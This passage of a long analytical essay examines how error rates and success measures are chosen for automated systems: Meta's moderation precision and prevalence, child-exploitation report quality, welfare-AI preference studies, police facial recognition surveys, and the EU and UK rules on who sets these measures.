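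Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, leaves out private messages and treats every view as equally harmful, so a death threat that 50 people see counts for less than a nude photo that 5,000 see. It also depends on how much people scroll. If they view 20% more posts but see the same number of violating ones, prevalence falls by a sixth.

Meta uses the term "enforcement precision" for the share of its removals that are correct. This figure depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam, 92% of them correctly, and 10 million threats of violence, only half of them correctly. Its overall precision is 91%. If spammers then post another 100 million copies of a link that the software detects without error, precision rises to 93%, even though half of the removals for threats are still mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) accounts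 for this when estimating how many posts the company has wrongly removed, by measuring precision separately for each type of violation and then adding up the results.

### The change of aim in January 2025

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those made against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes its response. The company kept searching for illegal and high-severity content but relied more on user reports for less severe violations. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required more than one review before a removal. In effect, Meta would now accept fewer wrongful removals to catch one more violation.

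Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out. Meta therefore simultaneously changed how hard it looked for violations and what it considered a violation.

| Facebook | Late 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spam removed | 730 million | 366 million |
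| Fake accounts removed | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |
| Prevalence of bullying and harassment | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Prevalence of violent and graphic content | 0.06–0.07% | about 0.09% |

Removals for hateful conduct fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and by the middle of the year it put the reduction at more than 75%. The proactive rate for bullying also dropped by 20% over three quarters, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. Meta had once presented a rising proactive rate as progress, but one would expect the rate to fall once a company decides to wait for users' reports.

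Critics say that Meta made fewer mistakes mainly because it checked less. SMEX (2025), a Lebanese digital rights group, argues that a platform looking for fewer violations will wrongly remove fewer posts even if its judgement has not improved. Meta's figures partly support this. Between December 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of removals that were mistakes fell by at most half, from about two in ten to about one in ten. For the number of mistakes to fall by 75%, the number of removals must have at least halved too. This estimate is rough because the 75% covers only the United States, while the later share is worldwide.

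Meta answers that prevalence hardly changed for most types of violation. If Meta removed far fewer posts and users saw barely more violating content, many of the earlier removals had protected almost nobody. This is a good argument, and some of Meta's critics accept part of it. The American digital rights group EFF condemned the new hate speech rules but thought the plans to rely less on automated flagging and add staff to review appeals were positive in theory.

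For hate speech, though, prevalence can't settle the dispute, because a post that Meta now permits doesn't count as violating, no matter how many people see it. SMEX makes this point and cites a report by the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, which found more harmful content aimed at LGBTQ people after January.

Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook did move, and over 18 months it roughly tripled.

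| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared such content, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reviewers' training and workflow, which affected labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
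| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Someone who sees 100 posts a day would go from seeing one such post every 15 days to one every 5. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that the new policy caused some of the increase. Some of it may also come from a change in how reviewers label posts, in which case the 2024 figures were too low. Meta could separate the two effects by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample of views from before the change and publishing the result.

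### One removal in ten

Meta's first worldwide figures on its moderation mistakes cover the third quarter of 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced, and less than 0.1% by mistake. Precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the number of wrongful removals, from which we can estimate the total number of removals.

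| Q3 2025 | Facebook | Instagram | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 36.5 million | 16.2 million | 52.7 million |
| Wrong share of removals | 10% | 13% | 11% |
| Implied removals | 365 million | 125 million | 490 million |

That comes to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day. As with the facial recognition figures, the two percentages differ only in the denominator. The mistakes were 0.1% of everything people posted and one in ten of the removals. Meta deserves credit for publishing both figures, but the smaller one appeared in the headline of Nightingale's article.

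By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong had therefore fallen from about 13% to 8%. If the number of removals stayed the same, that would mean about 10 million wrongful removals a quarter instead of 16 million.

Quarterly averages can obscure short spikes in errors. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta's summary does not include the length of that period or the number of posts the bug removed. If the number of wrongful removals doubled for three days, Meta would have wrongly removed about 1.7 million extra posts, but the quarterly total of wrongful removals would have risen by only 3%.

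### Who decides whether a removal was correct

Meta estimates precision by asking reviewers to relabel a sample of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may review an item, with a third to break a tie. A removal therefore counts as correct if Meta's reviewers agree that the post broke Meta's rules. This second review can catch a careless decision or a faulty classifier, but not a misunderstanding that most reviewers share, and it doesn't assess whether the rule was reasonable.

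Outsiders have checked parts of this process. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), a group of academics found the company's measures reasonable and its method for auditing accuracy well designed, "if executed as described". They also recommended giving users more ways to contribute to the rules. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), an auditor later examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated by the criteria Meta had specified. This is useful assurance that Meta followed its definitions, though Meta set them itself.

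The labels themselves can change. Prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in the second quarter of 2025, but Meta said this was due to better measurement and users had not seen more of it. Prevalence appeared to rise again at the end of the year, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in reviewers' training. Both explanations are plausible. If they are right, the figure can rise by half, and could also fall, with no change in what people see.

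This matters more now that Meta is using AI more for both enforcement and measurement. In 2025 it began using large language models to clear harmless posts from review queues, and said the models did better than human reviewers in some policy areas. In March 2026 it announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In those reports, Meta put adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% of views, down from 0.10–0.11%, and credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement.

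If the models that remove nudity and the models that measure it miss the same posts, measured prevalence will fall even if users see as much nudity as before. Meta could rule this out by having people label a random part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of views, with an optional correction for the model's errors. Across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with the number of user reports that Pinterest confirmed. Meta has relied more on user reports since January 2025. If its users behave like Pinterest's, those reports are a poor guide to how much violating content people see.

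### Counting reports of child sexual exploitation

Meta also publishes how many reports of suspected child exploitation it makes. US law requires platforms that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that makes the reports available to police around the world. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children.

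Report totals count flags but don't show how many were right or useful. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that such figures show only the level of reporting, not how common a crime is. Amazon AI Services is the extreme case, with more than a million reports sent in 2025. None included a location or a suspect, so police could not act on any of them, according to The Washington Times (2026).

German figures show how much the usable share of reports depends on the definition of "usable". The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, from all platforms. Of these, 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). But the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times (8% of the number of reports), according to heise online's *Sexual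 abuse*.

Neither percentage is an exact hit rate, because several reports may belong to one case and some of the other 48% may describe conduct that is illegal elsewhere. Some leads also fail for reasons unrelated to the platforms. The head of the BKA said that 75% of leads identify a suspect and expected this to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep IP address records for three months. Reports from the public are not clearly more accurate. The *Jahresbericht 2025* of Stopline, an Austrian hotline, says that on average only 25% of the reports it has handled since 1998 concerned illegal material.

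Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's division for exploited children, testified in a New Mexico lawsuit against Meta that about two thirds of specialist police units in the United States had at one point declined to accept the company's reports because of their poor quality. Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, relays McNulty's examples. Meta repeatedly reported the same viral images and memes. When someone had hacked an account, the report identified only the original owner, which led police to the wrong person. McNulty added that the reports had improved over the previous two years or so.

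NCMEC divides reports into referrals, which give police enough information to work with, and informational reports, which contain too little or concern images that many people have already reported. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists over 18.8 million referrals and over 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received, so the share of usable reports cannot be calculated simply from these totals. More than 10% of companies' reports contained too little information to show where the offence took place.

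In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NCMEC complained that many companies "regularly tout the number of reports" without disclosing that millions lack basic information. The letter appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Meta replied that it reports more than any of its peers because it invests more in detection, and that the quality of its reports is of the utmost importance. After Grassley questioned eight companies, NCMEC said that all of them had worked to significantly improve their reports and that police were receiving more reports they could act on, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

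### The case for reporting broadly

Child protection groups have a strong argument for accepting many wrong reports. If missing a child who is being abused is 100 times as bad as a wrong report, then under the threshold rule a platform should report whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1%. In 2025 NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, which is only about one in 400, but nobody would want a platform to miss them. More than 800 reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Repeated images matter too, because they show real victims. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times.

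Searching less would also mean fewer leads. In December 2020, when EU law first barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% until lawmakers passed an exemption. That exemption expired on April 3, 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026). Some of the lost reports would have been useless, but with a drop that large, some must have been useful.

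Reporting too broadly can cause missed cases, because every useless report takes time that an investigator could spend on a good one. When police units turned away Meta's reports, they turned away the correct ones too. A threshold of 1% makes sense only if someone can sort the reports quickly. That is a reason to count the reports police could use and the children they found, as well as the total number of reports.

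A platform can have a high total and still miss a lot. At the New Mexico trial, Brian Levine, a computer security researcher testifying for the state, described internal documents about some 8 million accounts that Meta knew had interacted inappropriately with children. About 31% of those accounts' friends were minors, whom they had found through Meta's recommendations.

### Wrongful bans and the Oversight Board

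People whom Meta wrongly accuses of child exploitation can lose their accounts. According to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*, more than 500 people told the broadcaster that Meta had wrongly banned them, and over 36,000 signed a petition. Not all were accused of exploitation, and some may have broken a rule. But Meta often reversed a ban soon after the BBC asked about it, which suggests that its ordinary appeals process had failed. Meta acknowledged a problem with bans of Facebook groups but denied a wider one.

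A former teacher from London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, was banned from Instagram in May under its exploitation rules. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then reviewed the case and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, it banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account. If Meta had used the moderator's decision to measure accuracy, it would have counted the May ban as correct.

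Meta's precision figure covers pieces of content, so it excludes bans like this. According to its description of content actioned, Meta publishes no figures on accounts except fake ones, and does not count posts that disappear because it has disabled the account. Meta can therefore count the removal of a single comment as a mistake without counting the loss of an account with years of photos and customers. Its summaries also do not show how many of its reports to NCMEC concerned accounts it later restored.

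The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, took its first case about a disabled account in 2026. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban on a user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. But Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the Board found that the delay had exposed her to intolerable risk.

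The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, many from people who said Meta had banned them for exploitation material they had never posted. Some said the company had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board responded that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process looks at the same information again. It wants platforms to let users explain themselves in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban.

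These are principles rather than formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot. The Board still has no authority to hear appeals from banned users and could take this case only because Meta referred it. Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and how many they refer to the police. These figures would fill a gap, but like content actioned, they would only count actions. The request does not cover how many bans were mistakes or how long people waited to get their accounts back. Meta could estimate the number of mistaken bans by reviewing a random sample of disabled accounts, as it already does with removed posts.

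## What people subject to these systems say should be measured

Operators chose most of the measures described so far. Some researchers have instead asked members of the public how they would weigh one kind of error against another, or accuracy against speed. The answers depend on whom the researchers ask and how they word the question.

### Welfare claimants: speed against wrongful refusals

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,249 people in the US and UK. The experiments measured how many extra wrongful refusals people would accept from an AI that decided benefit claims faster than public servants.

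The first experiment used a representative sample of 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were on welfare. In the scenarios, public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, while the AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly refused 5% to 30% more people. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought the other group would.

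The second experiment had 1,462 British participants, nearly half of them on Universal Credit, and a normal wait of four weeks. This time the researchers paid participants 3p for each prediction within five points of the other group's average.

| | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful refusals accepted for each week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
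| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' ratings | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low |

The gap between claimants and non-claimants is small compared with the variation among individuals. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the standard deviation of British ratings was 29 points, about five times the gap, so many claimants must have liked the AI more than many non-claimants did. But averaging the two groups together can still obscure the gap. If a fifth of the public is on welfare, the overall American average is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'.

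In Britain, claimants accurately predicted how willing non-claimants were to accept the AI (their small error could be due to chance), but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness. In the US, both groups were wrong by similar amounts. British non-claimants who knew claimants, or had once received other benefits, did not predict noticeably better than other non-claimants. Officials who have never claimed Universal Credit should therefore be cautious about guessing what claimants would accept.

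In the third experiment, 800 Americans, half of them on welfare, chose between two AI programs 30 times. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and wrongful refusals 9% less. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants overlook. A right of appeal may not be one of them, since telling some British participants that a human would hear appeals made no significant difference.

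The wording may have affected the results more than the difference between groups did. The first and third experiments both had a normal wait of eight weeks. In the third, participants accepted about 0.2% more wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in the wait, or 2.5% more for a wait one week shorter. That looks similar to the 2.4 percentage points in the first experiment, but the 2.5% was relative to a starting rate of 30%. It raises the rate to 30.75%, whereas 2.4 percentage points would raise it to 32.4%. Among 100,000 people entitled to benefits, those increases would mean 750 and 2,400 extra refusals. Participants may have reacted to the size of the percentage on the screen and not to the number of people it represented.

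### Job matching: a split over the denominator

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, inferred which metrics people preferred from their choices between models, instead of asking them directly. They showed 837 American crowdworkers a list of ten job applicants, with each person's race, level of expertise and whether an employer had hired them. The list also showed the predictions of two invented models, which differed on only two applicants. Participants chose the model they thought was better, then did the same for 19 more pairs. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to four measures of accuracy and three of fairness.

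Two groups with opposite priorities made up 89% of the crowdworkers sampled. One group, of 377 people, favoured specificity, and the other, of 368, favoured precision. Both measures improve when there are fewer false positives, which here are applicants the model wrongly predicted an employer would hire. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of applicants the employer turned down. Precision, or the hit rate, is the share of the model's recommendations that were correct. The crowdworkers seem to have split almost evenly over the same question on which the Metropolitan Police and Big Brother Watch disagree.

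The split may not be real, however. The two measures tend to rise and fall together, so when the estimated weight for one is too high, the estimate for the other tends to be too low. With only 20 choices to estimate seven weights, noise alone could produce two mirror-image groups of similar size. The two groups also hardly differed in age, income or politics, as one would expect if chance had sorted people into them.

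The other 92 people had definite views on fairness, but they disagreed. A group of 22 wanted the model to recommend equal shares of Black and white applicants. Its members were about 1.7 times as likely to be non-white as participants in general, but that figure is based on four people. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging everyone's preferences could marginalise such minorities.

The sample also left out the people with the most at stake. Every participant had a job, and 95% said they had experience developing machine-learning models. An unemployed applicant whom the software keeps rejecting might choose differently.

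### What surveys on police facial recognition leave out

In January 2025 the Home Office surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. According to *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 64% supported police use of the technology and 11% opposed it. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all.

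Respondents also read descriptions of particular uses and said how often each was acceptable. The headline figure depends on which answers one counts.

| Share who find it acceptable | Searching a database for a suspect | Live cameras looking for suspects | Officer photographing someone to check identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least sometimes | 97% | 88% | 84% |
| Usually or always | 81% | 59% | 50% |
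| Always | 36% | 24% | 17% |

From the same answers, a supporter of live cameras could quote 88% and an opponent 24%. Acceptance also depended on the area and the crime. In high-crime areas, 45% found live cameras always acceptable, compared with 14% in low-crime areas. Of the 306 people who had said it was never acceptable to use live cameras to find suspects, 54% then accepted it for murder.

None of the published questions includes an error rate. In the description of live cameras, an officer reviews a possible match and approaches the person, but respondents did not learn how often officers approach the wrong person. From a list of possible concerns, 49% chose false identification and 20% chose bias. Database searches were acceptable at least sometimes to 97% of respondents, but they answered months before the public learned that the software produced more wrong matches for some groups.

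A briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts the 64% in the same document as some actual error rates. These suggest three questions that a survey could ask:

- Would you accept live cameras that wrongly flag one in 315,000 faces?
- Would you accept live cameras if one alert in 208 is wrong?
- Would you accept database searches if, for Black women who are not in the database, one search in ten returns someone else?

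The first two describe the same cameras. The third comes from the National Physical Laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.80, which may not be the one police use. People might still respond differently to the first two if they react to the size of the number, as they may have done in the welfare experiments.

Telling people a system's error rate need not reduce their support for it. The Finnish adults whom Wernick and colleagues surveyed accepted far more false alarms than British police cameras produce, so a police force with a low error rate might gain support by including that rate in its survey questions.

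People also worry about misuse, which error rates don't measure. The most common concern in the Home Office survey, at 68%, was that someone might misuse or hack the technology. In a University of Reading survey of 1,001 people in January 2026, almost 80% were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly. Police could respond by counting searches that had no recorded reason or that used pictures collected for another purpose. POST gives police searches of the passport database, which holds images of over 45 million people, as a possible example of the second kind.

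National surveys are also less precise for smaller groups. The Home Office recruited extra people from ethnic minorities, but its sample included only 207 Black respondents, so any percentage for them has a margin of error of at least seven points. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid places with live cameras. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), which sets out plans for a law and a new oversight body, draws on the survey and on a separate public dialogue with under-represented groups. A survey is better for estimating how many people would avoid these places, while a dialogue is better for finding out their reasons.

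### Turning judgements into a cost ratio

An operator can use such judgements to set a threshold if it can turn them into a cost ratio. The simplest way is to ask people for the ratio directly, as Berk's team did with Philadelphia's probation department. But few people have a ratio in mind, and a sensible answer depends on what happens after someone is flagged. A person might accept sending ten unnecessary letters to find one overpayment, but not wrongly cutting off ten families' income to find it.

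In a paired comparison, participants choose which of two systems they prefer instead of giving a number. For each system, they see a confusion matrix, which is a table of right flags, wrong flags and missed cases. System A below is the invented welfare system from the first section, and system B is a stricter version.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 1,000 | 600 |
| Wrong flags | 4,000 | 800 |
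| Missed cases | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Rightly left alone | 94,000 | 97,200 |

System B wrongly flags 3,200 fewer people but misses 400 more overpayments, or eight fewer wrong flags for each extra miss. Someone who prefers B therefore thinks one miss is less bad than eight wrong flags. In the next pair of systems, the trade-off could be four wrong flags per miss, and in the one after that two or six, depending on the answer. If the number of wrong flags the person considers as bad as one miss is between 0 and 16, four answers narrow it to a range one unit wide. If that number is 5, the system would flag anyone whose chance of being overpaid exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 17%.

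The method assumes that people answer consistently and that the thousandth wrong flag is as bad as the first. One careless early answer can send the search in the wrong direction. Presentation also matters, because A and B both sound accurate when described by their false positive rates (4.1% and 0.8%) but poor when described by the share of their flags that are wrong (80% and 57%). Showing the counts avoids favouring either percentage, though people may struggle to picture 94,000 claimants.

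The relative weight people give to accuracy and fairness in one use of AI may not apply to another. Yokota and Nakao cite research finding that people favor accuracy over fairness more when software predicts cancer than when it predicts the severity of flu.

Paired comparisons also don't let people reject both systems. In the first two experiments by Dong and colleagues, participants could choose a public servant, and claimants did so more often than others. In the third, they had to choose an AI, so the results could not show this aversion to AI. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients would have had the same problem, because it wanted the city to abandon its model rather than adjust it.

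Deliberative panels give people time to question experts and challenge the options. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public*, 30 members of a citizens' council on biometrics discussed regulation for just over five hours across three online workshops in November 2022. They asked for stronger and more specific guidance, which is useful to a regulator but does not give an operator a threshold to meet. The panel was also small, so a 60% vote would have had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points even if the 30 members had been a random sample.

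### Combining opposed preferences

Suppose an agency measures everyone's preferences perfectly. It finds that claimants consider a missed case as bad as 2 wrong flags, caseworkers as bad as 10, and taxpayers as bad as 50. The groups would therefore want a case flagged when the probability that it is genuine exceeds 33%, 9% and 2% respectively. Averaging the three ratios gives 20.7, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.6%, while averaging the three thresholds gives 14.8%. Both methods weight the groups equally, but the second threshold is about three times the first.

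The median avoids this problem, because it gives a ratio of 10 and a threshold of 9% either way. But it is just the caseworkers' view, and would stay the same if claimants changed their ratio from 2 to 1. Counting each person instead of each group would favour taxpayers, who are the most numerous and the least likely to be flagged. Even with more precise surveys, the agency would still have to decide how much each group's view should count.

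### Whether people who may be flagged are too biased to choose

One objection to consulting people who may be flagged is that some of them gain from weak detection. Someone committing benefit fraud would prefer a high threshold for flagging people, and so would a wanted man who shops in Croydon. If their preferences count, victims and taxpayers may be worse off.

Some affected people do have this interest, but the studies above offer little evidence that it dominates their views. If claimants mainly wanted to protect their own payments, they would probably give wrongful refusals more weight than non-claimants did, but they gave them slightly less. This is only a partial test, because the experiments did not include missed fraud, so participants could not show a preference for more of it. In the job-matching study, employers and employees appeared in the two main groups in similar proportions,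 though this means little if those groups only reflect noise in the data.

Operators also have a stake in how success is measured, so if having a stake disqualified people from choosing the measure, it would disqualify operators too. Michigan's unemployment agency collected millions in penalties from people it had wrongly accused of fraud, and British police chiefs lowered a threshold after forces complained about losing leads.

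Letting people with no stake make the decision also has a drawback. British non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. The error was only about four points out of 100, but it would favour an agency that wanted to automate.

An agency could reduce the influence of self-interest by asking each group about the harm it knows best. Claimants can describe what six weeks without a payment did to their households, and many have bank statements to prove it. Victims can describe how a missed case harmed them. If the agency published both sets of answers before setting a ratio, outsiders could check the ratio against them.

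## Who has the authority to set the measure

An agency may ask claimants and victims what should count as success, but it does not have to follow their answers unless someone with authority over it requires it to. Six kinds of decision can set a measure, and affected people have a formal role in few of them.

| Where the measure is fixed | Who decides | What it can compel | Formal role for affected people |
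|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Operator and vendor | Credits or refunds from the vendor | Usually none |
| Operator's policy | Senior staff | Staff must follow it | None unless the operator consults them |
| Regulator's standard | Regulator or professional body | Ranges from advice to fines and bans | Sometimes a right to complain |
| Statute | Legislators | Whatever the law specifies | Voting and answering consultations |
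| Audit | Auditor | Access to records, rarely a change | Usually none |
| Court | Judges, on the questions a claimant raises | Declarations, orders or damages | They can sue |

### Contracts and police policies

New York's ShotSpotter contract counted every published alert as a success. A resident whom police stopped after a wrong alert was not a party to the contract and had no say in the formula. Buyers can write better measures into their contracts, but published test scores may not help them. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents, which are programs that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It looked for realistic public-sector tasks and for results that included cost and fairness, and found no benchmark that met all its criteria.

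The British government wants to buy police technology centrally through a new National Police Service, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). A national buyer could require every vendor to report the share of alerts that are wrong, which a single force may lack the bargaining power to do. But it could also spread a badly chosen measure to every force.

Once a force has bought a system, its own policy matters more. Under the Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy on live facial recognition, a senior officer must authorise each deployment. That officer considers whether the deployment is likely to achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the deployment strikes a fair balance with people's rights. The officers who apply for permission must supply an assessment of its effect on the community.

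The force also controls two settings that affect how many people it wrongly flags. One is the threshold, which it raised from 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024. The other is the length of the watchlist. Adding names increases false alerts. In a 2023 laboratory test at the older threshold, the software wrongly flagged about one face in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. The Met's lists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025.

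### Regulators that advise and regulators that enforce

The College of Policing's 0.1% limit on false alerts per face is guidance, and forces can depart from it if they have good reason. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can fine an organisation or order it to stop using personal data. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports police use of facial recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent. These conditions do not specify how many innocent people the technology may flag. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator was still urging forces to follow its recommendations.

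Scotland gives affected people a clearer role. It has a code on how police handle biometric data, such as face images and fingerprints. Since 2021, anyone who thinks police may have broken the code in handling their own data has been able to complain to a commissioner, who can investigate. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* says the system works "exceptionally well", though the commissioner is judging their own office. A complaint can enforce only what the code contains, so it would help someone worried about error rates only if the code covered error rates.

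### European and American rules

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation tools at least once a year. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by language. The European Commission prescribes templates for these reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for the templates in July 2025, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026.

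The Act does not define an error. Counting only the removals that users successfully appealed would give a much lower rate than rechecking a random sample. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Users who contest a removal have a right to an explanation, an internal complaint that software alone cannot decide, and a review by an outside body whose decisions do not bind the platform. They have no say in how the platform calculates its error rate.

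The EU's AI Act classes several police uses of AI as high-risk, along with software that helps decide who is eligible for public benefits. Developers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with the metrics they used. The developer therefore chooses the metrics, unless a later technical standard specifies them.

Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the risks of harm, and state what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups where appropriate, but the binding articles do not require it.

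The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They include live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most high-risk requirements, including those on accuracy and rights assessments, were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for systems like these.

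In the United States, the White House budget office issued guidance in April 2025 on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They must also seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply and can grant themselves waivers. The guidance does not bind state or local bodies, so it would not have applied to New York's police or Michigan's unemployment agency.

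These rules require operators or vendors to measure something and disclose the result. They mostly leave the choice of measure to the operator or vendor, and none of them sets a maximum error rate.

### Who would write Britain's standards

On November 4, 2026, the Home Office announced plans for a law on facial recognition in England and Wales. The law would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and create a watchdog to oversee police use. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would write a legally binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

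The watchdog appears set to have less authority over standards than the government first proposed. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which opened in December 2025, described a body with the power to "set standards". By November 2026 the plan was for the watchdog to "advise on standards". The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) still promises powers to enforce them. Under that plan, the watchdog would enforce a code written by the same ministers who are paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

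Ministers can argue that they are accountable to Parliament and an appointed regulator is not. Their record on testing is mixed. The Home Office commissioned the tests that revealed bias in the database software, but did not publish the results until 21 months after it received the first findings.

Many details are undecided. William Webster, who holds the existing oversight post of Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked who would determine whether each technology works and is acceptable, and how national standards would emerge. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asks whether the new body will have enough resources. This worry is reasonable because the biometrics part of his post had been vacant for almost a year before his appointment, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police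 facial recognition plan*.

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, wanted stricter rules. Under their proposal, a force would need the regulator's permission before any high-risk use and could use only certified technology. Statutory standards would specify how to evaluate a system scientifically, and the regulator would have a permanent public advisory function. In interviews with police, they found that police were susceptible to "snake oil" from vendors, which is a reason not to leave evaluation to individual forces.

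So far the public's formal role has been to answer the consultation. The Home Office received 1,261 online responses and 588 emails, but did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

### Auditors can choose a measure but rarely impose it

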